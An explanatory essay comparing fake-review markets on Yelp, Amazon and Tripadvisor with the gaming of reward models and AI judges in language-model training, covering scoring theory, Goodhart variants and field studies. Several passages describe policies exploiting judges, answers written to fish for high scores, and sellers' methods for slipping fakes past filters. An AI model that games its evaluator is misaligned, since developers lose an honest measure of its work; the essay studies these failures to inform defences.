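# Fake reviews on rating platforms and what they show about the gaming of reward models and AI judges

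## How ratings, reward models and AI judges produce a score

Online rating platforms such as Yelp, Tripadvisor, Google Maps and Amazon collect customer reviews and turn them into a quality score, a number meant to represent how good something is. Buyers use the score to choose, so a seller can profit from raising it without improving anything. Each platform therefore uses a filter to block or delete reviews it suspects are fake.

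AI developers now rely on quality scores too. A language model (a program that generates text) often has to do tasks that nobody can check mechanically, such as writing a tactful letter. To train it for these tasks, developers fit a second model to human judgements and use it to score the first model's answers. Training then favours answers that score well, even when they do so for bad reasons. Review filters and these scoring models are both learned evaluators, which are models that are fitted to data and used to score or filter items.

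### From a review to a sale

When a diner gives a restaurant five stars on Yelp, the review goes through recommendation software before it counts. According to Yelp, the software runs without human intervention and uses hundreds of signals about the review's quality and reliability and the user's activity. Users contributed about 22 million reviews in 2025. The software recommended about 70% of them and did not recommend 17%; Yelp's staff removed 11%, and reviewers took down the other 2%. Tripadvisor gives its moderators a larger role. Its automated checks approved 87.8% of the reviews submitted in 2024, rejected 7.3% and sent 4.9% to a human (Tripadvisor, 2025).

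None of these percentages measures how well a filter works. Measuring that requires ground truth, meaning labels that come from somewhere other than the evaluator under test. For example, a filter's false-positive rate is the share of honest reviews or sellers that it flags as fake, which nobody can compute without knowing which ones are honest. Yelp's 17% almost certainly includes many honest reviews, since the software also declines to recommend reviews with too little detail. Singhal and Pacheco (2025), in *Auditing Yelp’s Business Ranking and Review Recommendation Through the Lens of Fairness*, found that the software disproportionately classifies reviews by less-established users as "not recommended".

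If the diner's review passes, it enters the average. Yelp (2024) computes a restaurant's stars from recommended reviews only and rounds to the nearest half star. The set of recommended reviews can change later, as the software gathers more data on the reviewer and the business. Because of the rounding, a single review can change the displayed rating by half a star. A restaurant with 20 reviews and an average of 3.2 shows three stars, but one more five-star review raises the average to 3.29 and the display to three and a half. At a restaurant with 500 reviews and the same average, that review would raise the average by less than 0.004. Since 2023 Yelp has also displayed the average to one decimal place, which makes the jump less stark. Amazon uses a model instead of a simple average and gives more weight to recent reviews and to reviews from verified purchases.

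The score then affects who sees the business. Google tells business owners that more reviews and positive ratings can improve their position in local search results, so a review can bring in customers who never read it.

Michael Luca of Harvard Business School estimated in *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2011) that one extra Yelp star raises a restaurant's revenue by 5 to 9%. Restaurants with better ratings usually serve better food too, so Luca used Yelp's rounding to separate the effect of the displayed score from that of quality. An average of 3.24 appears as three stars and an average of 3.26 as three and a half. Two such restaurants are nearly the same in quality, so a jump in revenue at the threshold most likely comes from the display. The effect appeared in independent restaurants but not in chains. The data cover only Seattle restaurants from 2003 to 2009, according to Harvard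 Magazine's *HBS Study Finds Positive Yelp Reviews Boost Business* (2011), but the study measures the effect of the displayed score, which is what buyers of fake reviews pay to raise.

### Kinds of fake review

A fake review is one that does not reflect a genuine experience, or whose content someone bought without disclosing it. British law bans both, as separate offences. *Fake reviews* (2025), the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) guidance on a 2024 consumer law, uses "fake" only for reviews that claim to be based on a genuine experience but are not. If someone commissioned a review and readers cannot tell, the guidance calls it a "concealed incentivised review".

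Self-promotion, in which owners, employees or their associates praise their own business, made up 54% of the fraud Tripadvisor counted in 2024. Businesses attack rivals the same way, with one-star reviews instead of five-star ones. Paid reviews often come from software or from strangers whom a broker recruits on social media. In one arrangement the CMA describes, the reviewer buys the product and is refunded after posting praise. Because a real purchase is on record, the review could earn the extra weight Amazon gives to verified buyers.

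Undisclosed incentives are harder to classify, because the reviewer may be an ordinary customer who did use the product. The incentive can be a discount, a free stay, or a refund for deleting the critical part of an earlier review. Sellers in Britain may offer incentives as long as the review discloses them and reflects a genuine experience, whereas Yelp prohibits incentivized reviews altogether. Definitions therefore differ between platforms, as do the counts they publish. Google, for example, blocked or removed over 292 million policy-violating reviews on Maps in 2025 (Samantaray, 2026, *New ways we’re protecting businesses on Maps*), though not every violation is a fake.

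### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides training on human preferences into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimize the language model against the reward model's scores.

A reward model is a model trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. The raw material is simple: an annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The reward model is usually itself a language model, with an added output that returns a single number *r* for each answer. What links these numbers to the annotators' choices is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) gives in its standard form.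 The probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1. Then the predicted probability that an annotator picks A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. It does this by lowering the average penalty over the whole dataset, where the penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B.

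The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%. A raw score therefore has no meaning on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the fitting as logistic regression on reward differences and calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

A restaurant's star rating summarizes people's reviews of that restaurant. A reward model scores new answers that no human has seen, by extrapolating from people's opinions of other answers. In this respect, it is more like the review filter, which also has to classify new items, than like an average star rating.

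### How an AI judge grades

An AI judge is a language model that developers prompt or fine-tune to grade answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common formats. The judge can score a single answer, say from 1 to 10, pick the better of two answers, or grade an answer against a reference answer. A reference answer is useful for factual questions where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. Developers put the criteria in the prompt and often tell the judge to give its reasoning before the grade.

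In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a judge's grades as a training signal. They mostly used single scores from 0 to 9, because pairwise comparison takes far more computation (comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 gradings, against eight for single scores). A whole number is a coarse signal, so they averaged the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each. A judge that gives 60% to a score of 7 and 40% to a score of 8 yields a reward of 7.4. After preliminary runs produced answers written to fish for high scores, they added a rule against such answers to the grading prompt.

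When a judge can only accept or reject an answer, its false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. In a fake-review filter, by contrast, a false positive is a genuine review flagged as fake, which hurts an honest reviewer.

### Optimizing a policy

The model in training is called the policy. The simplest way to optimize its answers is best-of-*n* sampling, in which the policy generates *n* answers to a prompt (16, for example), the evaluator scores them all, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. The policy itself does not change.

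Reinforcement learning changes the policy. In the runs by Liu and colleagues, the policy wrote eight answers to each prompt and the judge scored them. The training algorithm compared each score with the group's average, then made the words of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable. It would reinforce an answer that scored 7.5 in a group averaging 6, whatever the reason for the score. The runs lasted up to 1,200 such steps, each starting from the policy produced by the previous one.

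KL divergence measures how far this process has moved the policy's outputs from those of the starting policy. It is the average, over the answers the trained policy produces, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become since the start. The unit is the nat; one nat corresponds to answers that have typically become about 2.7 times as probable. For best-of-*n*, KL divergence is exactly log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to put their experiments on a common scale. Sixteen samples give 1.8 nats, a thousand give 5.9, and 60,000 give only about 10. Reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence for a similar gain in score, and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization between the two methods. Developers can also subtract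 a penalty for KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point.

Training optimizes a score called the proxy reward, which stands in for the gold reward. The gold reward is a better measure of quality, ideally the considered judgement of the people the answers are for. Human labels are expensive, so researchers often simulate the gold reward. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of human annotators and trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. Liu and colleagues did much the same with a large judge and several smaller ones. This makes the gold reward easy to measure throughout training, but the gold model is still a learned evaluator, and a policy may also find answers that it overrates. Overoptimization means optimizing the proxy so far that the gold reward levels off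 or falls.

A flaw in a judge does little harm until optimization leads a policy to exploit it. Exposure is how often the policy produces an exploit multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. If a judge accepts 40% of wrong answers of a certain type, and the starting policy writes one such answer in a thousand, exposure is 0.04%. If training raises that rate to one answer in two, exposure rises to 20% with the same judge.

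### Two points of attack

Someone can get an undeserved score by corrupting the data used to calculate it or by producing an item that a fixed evaluator misjudges. A fake review normally does both, since it has to pass the filter as honest and then becomes part of the average once published. But the data can also be corrupted without any review that the filter misjudges. In what the CMA calls catalogue abuse, a seller attaches the reviews of one product to a different one. The second product's score is then wrong, even though every review may be honest and a filter would find nothing to catch in the text.

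A policy in training normally has only the second route, because developers fit the reward model and freeze it before training the policy against it, so the policy's answers never enter the comparisons used to fit it. In some set-ups, the policy's behaviour does affect the reward model's data. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a simulated robot arm attempts a task, a vision-language model labels which attempts look better, and the system refits the reward model to those labels before the next round. But the labels still come from a separate model, so the arm could corrupt them only by making attempts that this model misjudges.

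This distinction affects which platform defences could be useful in AI training. Limiting how far one review can move an average protects the data, but it has no obvious counterpart for a frozen reward model. Making a filter harder to fool might have a counterpart, depending on how well the parts of the two systems correspond. The pairing below is a hypothesis to be tested.

| Rating platform | AI training | Where the match may fail |
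|---|---|---|
| Seller | Policy | Sellers pay for fakes and risk penalties; a policy in training has no such costs |
| Review | Answer | A review is one vote in an average; an answer gets a score of its own |
| Filter | Reward model or AI judge | Sellers mostly learn only whether a review stays up; training returns a score for every answer |
| Buyer's later experience | Gold reward | Buyers find out by using the product; developers have to pay for a separate measurement |

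## What theory predicts when a score can be manipulated

Economists and computer scientists have modelled manipulated scores since at least the early 2000s. In most of their models, a designer sets the rule that turns data into a score or decision, and someone who wants a good result spends money or effort to change the data. The predictions differ widely, mostly because the models make different assumptions about how expensive or difficult manipulation is and what each side knows.

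### When fake praise carries information

*Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums* (Dellarocas, 2006) shows that fake reviews can make ratings more informative. In the paper's model, firms pay to post anonymous praise of their own products, and consumers read it mixed in with honest opinions. Consumers learn more from the forum than they would without manipulation if better firms manipulate more than worse firms do, and less if worse firms manipulate more.

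Suppose two hotels deserve four and three stars. If the better hotel buys enough praise to add 0.6 stars and the worse one adds 0.2, their ratings become 4.6 and 3.2. The gap has grown from 1 to 1.4 while the random noise in honest reviews has stayed the same, so a traveller is less likely to mistake the worse hotel for the better one. If the worse hotel adds 0.6 stars and the better one adds 0.2, the gap shrinks to 0.6.

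The outcome depends on who gains more from an extra fake review after paying for it. A good hotel might gain more because it turns first-time guests into regulars, or a bad hotel might because the good one is already full. Mayzlin (2006) modelled a similar situation in *Promotional Chat on the Internet* and found that firms spend more on promoting inferior products. Theory alone does not determine whether good or bad hotels buy more fake reviews, but field studies have since tested this.

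Even informative manipulation can waste money. Dellarocas found that when honest opinions are precise enough, society and firms of every quality would be better off if nobody could manipulate. But a firm that stops alone will be underrated. If travellers assume that every hotel has added half a star, they will read an honest 4.0 as a 3.5. Filters that make manipulation more expensive reduce the waste. As the volume of reviews grows, firms gain more from such filters than consumers do, presumably because consumers with plenty of honest reviews can already judge quality well.

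This "rat race" requires readers who expect inflation and correct for it. Reinforcement learning makes a crude correction of this kind when it compares each answer's score with the average of its group. If all eight answers to a prompt contain the same trick, none gains an advantage, but if only two contain it, the algorithm treats their higher scores as a sign of better answers.

### Editing spam until it passes

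*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game in which the spammer changes each message as little as possible to get it past the filter. The filter, naive Bayes, weights each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the weights and blocks the message if the total is too high. A spammer who knows the weights can lower the total by adding innocent words. In the experiments, the spammer gained 20 points for getting a message through and lost 1 point for each added word, so the spammer could add up to 20 words without a net loss.

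In a collection with 481 spam messages, the standard filter missed 94 before the spammer edited them and all 481 afterwards. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that allows for the edits. For each incoming message, it identifies the original spam messages that the spammer would have turned into this one and counts their probability as evidence of spam. Under the same attack, the new filter missed 93 spam messages and blocked none of the 2,412 legitimate ones. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the standard filter missed 408 and the new one missed 164.

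The new filter does so well partly because its designers know exactly what the spammer will do. In the model, both sides fully know each other's costs, and the spammer knows the original filter's weights but assumes that the filter will not adapt. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called perfect knowledge of the classifier unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough to defeat it. They found efficient ways to reverse-engineer linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as naive Bayes does, so keeping the weights secret may only delay an attack.

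Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, and it never settled when the spammer could add words. After the spammer had used certain innocent words heavily, the next filter treated them as signs of spam. The spammer switched to other words, the following filter treated the first set as innocent again, and the spammer went back to it. Developers who patch an AI judge against the latest exploit could end up in a similar loop if they drop older exploits from its training data.

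### Moving the cut-off

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models a designer who plans for gaming before publishing a classifier. Once the classifier is published, each person changes their features only if acceptance is worth more than the change costs. The designer wants to classify people by their original features.

Suppose a platform wants to accept everyone whose true quality is above 5. Acceptance is worth 20 to a candidate and each unit of apparent quality costs 10 to fake, so anyone less than 2 units below the cut-off will game it. With a public cut-off of 5, everyone above 3 gets in. If the platform raises the cut-off to 7, only candidates above 5 get in. A candidate at 4.5 would have to spend 25 to gain 20, while a candidate at 5.5 spends 15 and gets in.

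Raising the cut-off from 5 to 7 also shifts all the spending from unqualified candidates to qualified ones between 5 and 7, who have to exaggerate to get what they deserve. If some candidates face a higher cost of 20 per faked unit, they can afford at most one unit, and those between 5 and 6 miss out even though they qualify. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) shows that making a classifier more robust to gaming can widen the gap in costs between disadvantaged and advantaged groups. Something similar may explain why Yelp's software filters out more reviews by less-established users, who would need time and effort to build a credible profile.

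A shifted cut-off is optimal when costs are "separable", Hardt and colleagues' term for when each state has its own cost and moving between two states costs the difference. In their example, a school uses the number of books at home to predict how well a pupil will do, and going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. With separable costs, a designer can efficiently learn a near-optimal classifier from labelled examples. With arbitrary costs, even getting close to the optimum is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls separability "a strong and somewhat unrealistic requirement".

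Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian recommendation site, half of them spam. They assumed that spammers lose little by changing features such as the number of words, and ten times as much by removing a web link or phone number, because that defeats the purpose of the spam. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was only a little gaming and these assumptions were somewhat wrong. But they simulated the gaming by computing each spammer's best response, so real spammers had no chance to try tactics the researchers had not thought of.

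Moving the cut-off works only if faking is expensive. In the example, if faking one unit cost 1 instead of 10, the platform would need a cut-off of 25, which is impossible on a ten-point scale. If faking cost nothing, no cut-off would separate anyone. A policy in training incurs no penalty for an exploit unless developers subtract one for KL divergence, and that penalty also applies to genuine improvements.

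### How much weight to give the data

Rankings and prices respond to a score by degrees, so the designer has to choose how strongly they should respond. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, studied this choice and gave fake reviews on Amazon as one application. In their model, a seller's observed rating is

$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma$$

Here *η* is the average rating from genuine users, *γ* is the seller's ability or willingness to cheat, *m* is how easy manipulation is in general, and *β* is the weight the platform gives to the rating. The platform estimates quality as *βx* plus a constant and wants this estimate to be as close to *η* as possible. The more weight it gives to ratings, the more sellers inflate them.

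Suppose *η* and *γ* are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, and *m* is also 1. With the best choice of constant, the platform's average squared error is

$$(1-\beta)^2 + \beta^4$$

The first term comes from underreacting to real differences in quality, and the second comes from manipulation. A naive platform sets *β* to 1 because ratings matched quality in data from before anyone had a reason to cheat. Its error is then 1, the same as if it ignored ratings. A platform that keeps re-estimating *β* from manipulated data until it stops changing ends up at 0.68, with an error of 0.32. The best *β* is 0.59, with an error of 0.29.

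Lowering the weight below 0.68 helps because 0.68 already fits the data, so a small reduction barely worsens the fit, and the drop in manipulation more than makes up for it. The lower weight is hard to stick to because once sellers have adapted to 0.59, a fresh regression on their ratings would give 0.74.

In this example, re-estimating achieves most of the improvement. Lowering the weight further can matter far more if worse sellers cheat more, which Frankel and Kartik consider plausible for fake reviews. In an extreme case, the re-estimated weight is almost useless and the best weight is almost perfect. But if worse sellers cheat more and manipulation is weak overall, the best weight is above the naive weight of 1, because manipulation compresses the differences between ratings. It is still lower than the re-estimated weight.

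The score loses information because sellers differ in *γ*. If all sellers had the same *γ*, the platform could subtract the same inflation from everyone. By the same reasoning, a platform with several kinds of data should give more weight to those that are harder to manipulate, as Amazon does with verified purchases.

The model assumes that manipulation produces nothing of value. If the designer also wants to encourage effort, the result can reverse. This applies to AI training, where the reward is meant to change the policy's answers. A developer who lowers the reward's weight relative to the KL penalty should expect less exploitation but also less improvement.

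### Limiting the damage from many accounts

On many platforms, one person can open any number of accounts. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, by Resnick and Sami, describes a way to limit the damage those accounts can do. Their influence limiter works with a system that predicts what a user will like. Ratings from other accounts arrive one at a time, and each shifts the prediction. When the user later rates the item, the system checks whether each earlier rating moved the prediction towards the user's opinion or away from it. An account can never do more damage than the good it has done so far, plus a small starting allowance.

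If the designer plans for *n* = 100 fake accounts and tolerates total damage of *c* = 1, each account starts with an allowance of 0.01. Together the 100 accounts can do net damage of at most 1, however they rate. An attacker can earn more influence by rating honestly for a while, but those honest ratings improve the recommendations by as much as the extra influence could later worsen them.

Honest newcomers start with the same small allowance, so the system ignores part of what they know. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater is at most on the order of log(*n*/*c*). With *c* at 1, planning for 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100 therefore only doubles this bound. They also proved that any method with the same guarantee must, in the worst case, lose information on this order, because it is hard to distinguish an informed newcomer from a random guesser until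 the newcomer has rated many items. Against an unlimited number of fake accounts, a robust system would have to discard everything honest raters contribute.

The guarantee counts only the immediate damage from each rating. An attacker might still place ratings that distort later predictions, and this is easier in a recommender than in a market because the attacker can anticipate how a well-known algorithm will react. Later work proves limits on manipulation in other settings. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* proves a limit on the damage from each malicious member of a community whose members decide whether to deal with one another. *PORE*, by Jia, Liu and colleagues, gives a method for making any existing recommender provably robust to fake users.

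In AI training, influence limits could apply to annotators but not to a policy, which contributes no ratings. The limits also need ground truth, which the recommender gets from the user's own later rating. A developer would need trusted labels instead.

### Selection on error and adversaries

A score can also fail when nobody is trying to cheat. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is often quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

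Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high score also selects for error in the score. If a score is true quality plus random noise, the top-scoring items tend to have lucky errors as well as high quality. When quality and noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, an answer that scores 4 points above average is expected to be only 2 points better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says this form of Goodhart seems the easiest to beat, because Bayes' theorem shows how far to adjust the score. But in this example the adjustment halves every score's distance from the average, which does not change the ranking, so best-of-*n* sampling would still pick the same answer.

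If errors in the score are normally distributed, the harm is mild because quality still rises with the score, but more slowly. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the harm can be worse when huge errors are more common than huge differences in quality. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, a higher score goes with lower quality among the top-scoring items. A decline in the gold reward therefore doesn't prove that a policy is working against its developers.

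In extremal Goodhart, optimization leads to items unlike any that people used to check the score. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low at speeds beyond its design limits. Similarly, a reward model may rank ordinary answers well but strange ones badly, because annotators never compared strange ones.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and optimization then produces longer answers that are no better.

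In adversarial Goodhart, an agent pursuing its own aim makes a measure unreliable. One type is the cobra effect, named after a story about colonial India in which officials paid for dead cobras and people started breeding them. A seller who buys reviews closely fits the cobra effect, because the platform rewards high ratings to encourage quality and the seller finds a cheaper way to get them.

A policy can exploit a judge without having any aim, because selection alone can spread an exploit that scores well. This is regressional or causal Goodhart at first, and extremal Goodhart becomes more likely as the policy moves further from where it started. Gao and colleagues did not expect the models they tested in 2022 to be capable of adversarial strategies, and warned that their results might not hold for models that were. Text that looks strategic does not prove intent. For example, the answers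 that fished for high scores in the preliminary runs by Liu and colleagues could have come from reinforcement without any plan.

Intent affects which exploits a policy can find, because selection can reinforce only what the policy already writes. If one answer in a thousand contains an exploit and the policy writes eight answers per prompt, the exploit appears for about one prompt in 125, often enough for training to reinforce it. An exploit that occurs once in a trillion answers will almost certainly never appear unless training reaches it through smaller steps that also raise the score. A seller, or a policy that reasons about its judge, could work out such an exploit and use it on the first attempt.

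### Costs, search and speed

The advice from these models depends on quantities that somebody has to measure. In Frankel and Kartik's model, the best weight is 1 when manipulation is impossible and falls towards 0 as it becomes effortless, so a platform must estimate how easily its sellers can cheat before it can use the result. Hardt and colleagues described the cost figures in their experiment as rather arbitrary. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) removes the assumption that the designer knows people's costs and true features. Instead, the designer learns from how people respond to a series of classifiers and aims to do nearly as well over time as the best fixed classifier.

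A manipulator's ability to find exploits is just as uncertain. The spammers and candidates in these models find their best response immediately, but a real seller may overlook an inexpensive trick for years. How quickly a policy finds a flaw depends on how often its starting version writes the exploit, and developers can estimate that frequency only for exploits they already know how to recognize.

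An equilibrium also does not show how long each side takes to react. Suppose sellers need four weeks to find a way past a new filter, and the platform needs one week to notice and close the gap. Fakes then get through in one week out of five. If these times are reversed, fakes get through in four weeks out of five. A policy trained against a frozen judge is a more extreme case, because the judge does not react until the run ends.

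## Field studies of sellers who buy reviews

Theory does not settle whether better or worse businesses buy more fake reviews, or whether buying them is profitable. Only data from real platforms can answer these questions, but sellers do not disclose which reviews they buy. The first field studies therefore inferred which reviews were fake from patterns in published reviews. Later researchers found where sellers recruit reviewers and tracked the products those sellers were promoting.

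### Inferring fakes from who would gain

Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) compared hotel reviews on Expedia and TripAdvisor. Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked through the site, whereas anyone could post on TripAdvisor, so faking was much cheaper there. A gap between the two sites is weak evidence of faking, because their users may have different tastes. They therefore focused on independent hotels whose owner has a single property. They argued that these hotels gain most from fake reviews, presumably because a chain that gets caught damages its whole brand. The reviews were consistent with this, according to the summary in *The Market for Fake Reviews* by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021).

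Luca and Zervas (2016) studied restaurants, using reviews that Yelp's filter had rejected as a proxy for fake reviews. He and colleagues report that these were more common for independent restaurants, restaurants with low ratings and restaurants with more close competitors. The result for independents fits Luca's earlier finding that an extra star raises their revenue but not that of chains. The link with competition is harder to interpret, because rivals may have posted some of the rejected reviews as attacks.

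Rejected reviews are an imperfect stand-in for fake ones because Yelp's filter also rejects honest reviews. If it makes this mistake at the same rate for all restaurants, differences between them are only harder to detect. But if independent restaurants attract more reviewers with sparse profiles, the filter would reject more of their reviews even if nobody cheated.

### A market for verified purchases

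In the published version of *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) directly observed sellers trying to buy reviews. Amazon sellers recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups, which anyone can find by searching for "Amazon Review". Research assistants joined these groups, picked posts roughly at random and identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were soliciting five-star reviews between October 2019 and June 2020. On an average day in 2020 there were about 23 such groups, each with around 16,000 members and 568 new requests, though the same people may have belonged to several.

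The seller posts a photo and search terms but no link, to avoid detection by Amazon. The reviewer finds the product, buys it and posts a five-star review. Sellers prefer long reviews with photos, posted at least ten days after the purchase. The seller then refunds the price through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller added a payment averaging $6.24. Sellers accepted only reviewers in the United States who had already reviewed other products.

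Because the reviewer actually buys the product, Amazon labels the review a "Verified Purchase". In the data from He and colleagues, this label appeared on 98% of the reviews that Amazon later deleted and 96% of those it left up. The share of verified reviews rose by about two percentage points when sellers began recruiting reviewers. The label shows that someone bought the product, but not whether the seller reimbursed them, so it did not help separate fake reviews from honest ones. Frankel and Kartik argue for giving more weight to data that is hard to manipulate, but their argument applies only while the data remains hard to manipulate.

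The badge does make each fake more expensive, because the seller has to give away a unit. Without an extra payment to the reviewer, the cost is

$$\text{cost} = m + p\,(t + f + a)$$

where *m* is the cost of making the product, *p* is its price, *t* is sales tax (6.56% on average), *f* is PayPal's fee (2.9%) and *a* is Amazon's commission (usually 8% or 15%). He and colleagues compare two products that both sell for $25. Suppose Amazon's commission is 8%. If the first product costs $15 to make, a fake review costs $19.37 and each extra sale earns $8, so the review pays for itself after 2.4 extra sales. If the second costs $20 to make, a fake costs $24.37, each extra sale earns $3, and the seller needs 8.1. At the same price, the cheaply made product has more to gain, and it is probably the worse of the two.

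The same arithmetic discourages sellers from sabotaging rivals. A seller who wanted a fake one-star review of a rival's $25 product would have to reimburse the full price plus tax and fees, about $27, and many other competitors would share the customers the review drove away.

### Ratings and sales around a campaign

Most of the products whose sellers bought reviews already had good ratings. When the sellers began recruiting reviewers, the products averaged 4.4 stars, against 4.2 for products on the same search pages, and only 14% had fewer than four stars. Half already had at least 45 reviews, and only 94 of the 1,500 were in their first month on Amazon. On Yelp, by contrast, suspected fakes clustered at restaurants with low ratings. However, earlier campaigns that nobody observed may already have inflated the Amazon ratings.

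Half the campaigns lasted six days or less, and the mean was 23 days. The average rating of new reviews rose from 4.3 to about 4.5 stars, then began to fall after two weeks. The number of reviews per week nearly doubled, and estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. Sales and ratings fell once recruiting stopped, but the products still ranked higher in Amazon's search results two months later.

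None of these changes isolates the effect of the fake reviews, because sellers tended to start recruiting reviewers when sales were falling, and many cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time.

### Amazon's purge of March 2020

In mid-March 2020 Amazon temporarily deleted far more reviews than usual, and without its usual delay, which made a better comparison possible. Sellers who had just started recruiting reviewers lost the reviews they were paying for. They had made the same decision as other sellers who bought reviews, but at an unlucky time, so their products show roughly what happens when a seller tries to buy reviews and fails.

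The later version of the study, in He's *Essays on Platform Policies, Ratings and Innovation* (2023), compares 78 of these unlucky products with 1,412 whose sellers started recruiting at other times. The unlucky products were older and had more reviews, so the researchers matched the two groups on age, rating and number of reviews, which left 48 unlucky products and 987 others. They then compared how the two groups changed after each product's first Facebook post.

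The outcome was sales rank, Amazon's ordering of products by sales, where lower is better. The unlucky products' rank rose by about 22%, which suggests that sales would have kept falling without the fakes. Relative to that baseline, products that got their fake reviews had a 31% lower rank, which left them about 16% below their earlier rank (1.22 × 0.69 ≈ 0.84). A 31% lower rank does not mean 31% more sales, since rank only orders products. The 2021 draft gives 45.5% instead of 31% for the same regression coefficient of −0.375, but 45.5% is the change when a logarithm rises by 0.375, and a fall of 0.375 corresponds to a drop of 31%.

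The comparison is credible only if Amazon did not single out particular products, and it seems to have targeted reviewers instead. The purge removed 3.2% of the reviews in the sample but affected 40.6% of the products. Among reviewers who lost any reviews and had at least five in the data, 78% lost all of them. When the researchers reran the analysis as if the purge had happened four weeks earlier or later, the difference between the groups disappeared. The recruited reviewers' own purchases also count as sales, but both groups had them, so they should largely cancel out.

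The estimate is imprecise, though, because it rests on only 48 unlucky products. Its standard error implies a 95% range from about 14% to 45%. The purge also coincided with the first pandemic lockdowns in the United States. The analysis removes week-by-week changes common to all products, but not the effect of any shock that hit these 48 unusually hard.

### Deletion and profit

At other times Amazon deleted many reviews, but slowly. He's dissertation reports that 43% of the reviews posted on the average recruiting product eventually disappeared, against 23% for comparison products. The gap suggests Amazon could recognize many of the fakes. Neither figure is an error rate, because recruiting products also received honest reviews and some comparison products may have bought fakes elsewhere. The researchers also began collecting the comparison products' reviews later, in August 2020, which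 could explain part of the gap.

The deleted reviews averaged 4.65 stars, compared with 4.24 for the rest. They were also longer and had more photos, which is what sellers ask for. But Luca and Zervas had found that Yelp's filter was less likely to reject longer reviews. Whether a feature indicates honesty or fraud can vary by platform, depending on what the people writing fakes have learned to imitate.

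Half of the deleted reviews stayed up for at least 53 days, and the mean was over 100. By then most campaigns had finished.

How long Amazon takes to delete a fake review can determine whether the seller profits from it. As an invented example, suppose a review costs the seller $35 and adds $2 of profit for each day it is live. The seller breaks even after 17.5 days, so they lose $15 if Amazon deletes the review after 10 days and make $71 if Amazon deletes it after 53.

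In this example, deleting every fake would not deter anyone if each one stayed up for 53 days. If the platform deleted some fakes on day 10 and the rest on day 53, it would have to delete about 83% of them on day 10 for the average fake to lose money.

Platforms could also penalize sellers enough to make fake reviews unprofitable. He and colleagues saw no sign that Amazon banned the sellers or moved their products down in search results, and products kept their better search position even after Amazon deleted many of the fakes. The researchers suggest demoting a product when the platform deletes its fake reviews. In the example, a demotion that cost the seller more than $71 per fake would remove the profit even with a 53-day delay.

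Actual fake reviews probably take longer to pay back than the invented one. In *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024) simulated how long a fake review would take to recover its cost if it stayed up. They put this cost at roughly the product's manufacturing cost plus 25% of its price. For most products whose sellers bought reviews, a fake review would break even within a few quarters. That is well beyond 53 days, so on these estimates many of the deleted reviews lost money, and buying reviews is profitable because other fake reviews stay up.

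### Do better or worse sellers buy more?

On Amazon, worse products seem to buy more fake reviews, which in Dellarocas's model makes ratings less informative.

After sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%. Two months after the campaign, that share exceeded 20% for products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when recruiting began. These newer products look especially poor, although fake reviews could in principle help a good new product that has no reputation yet.

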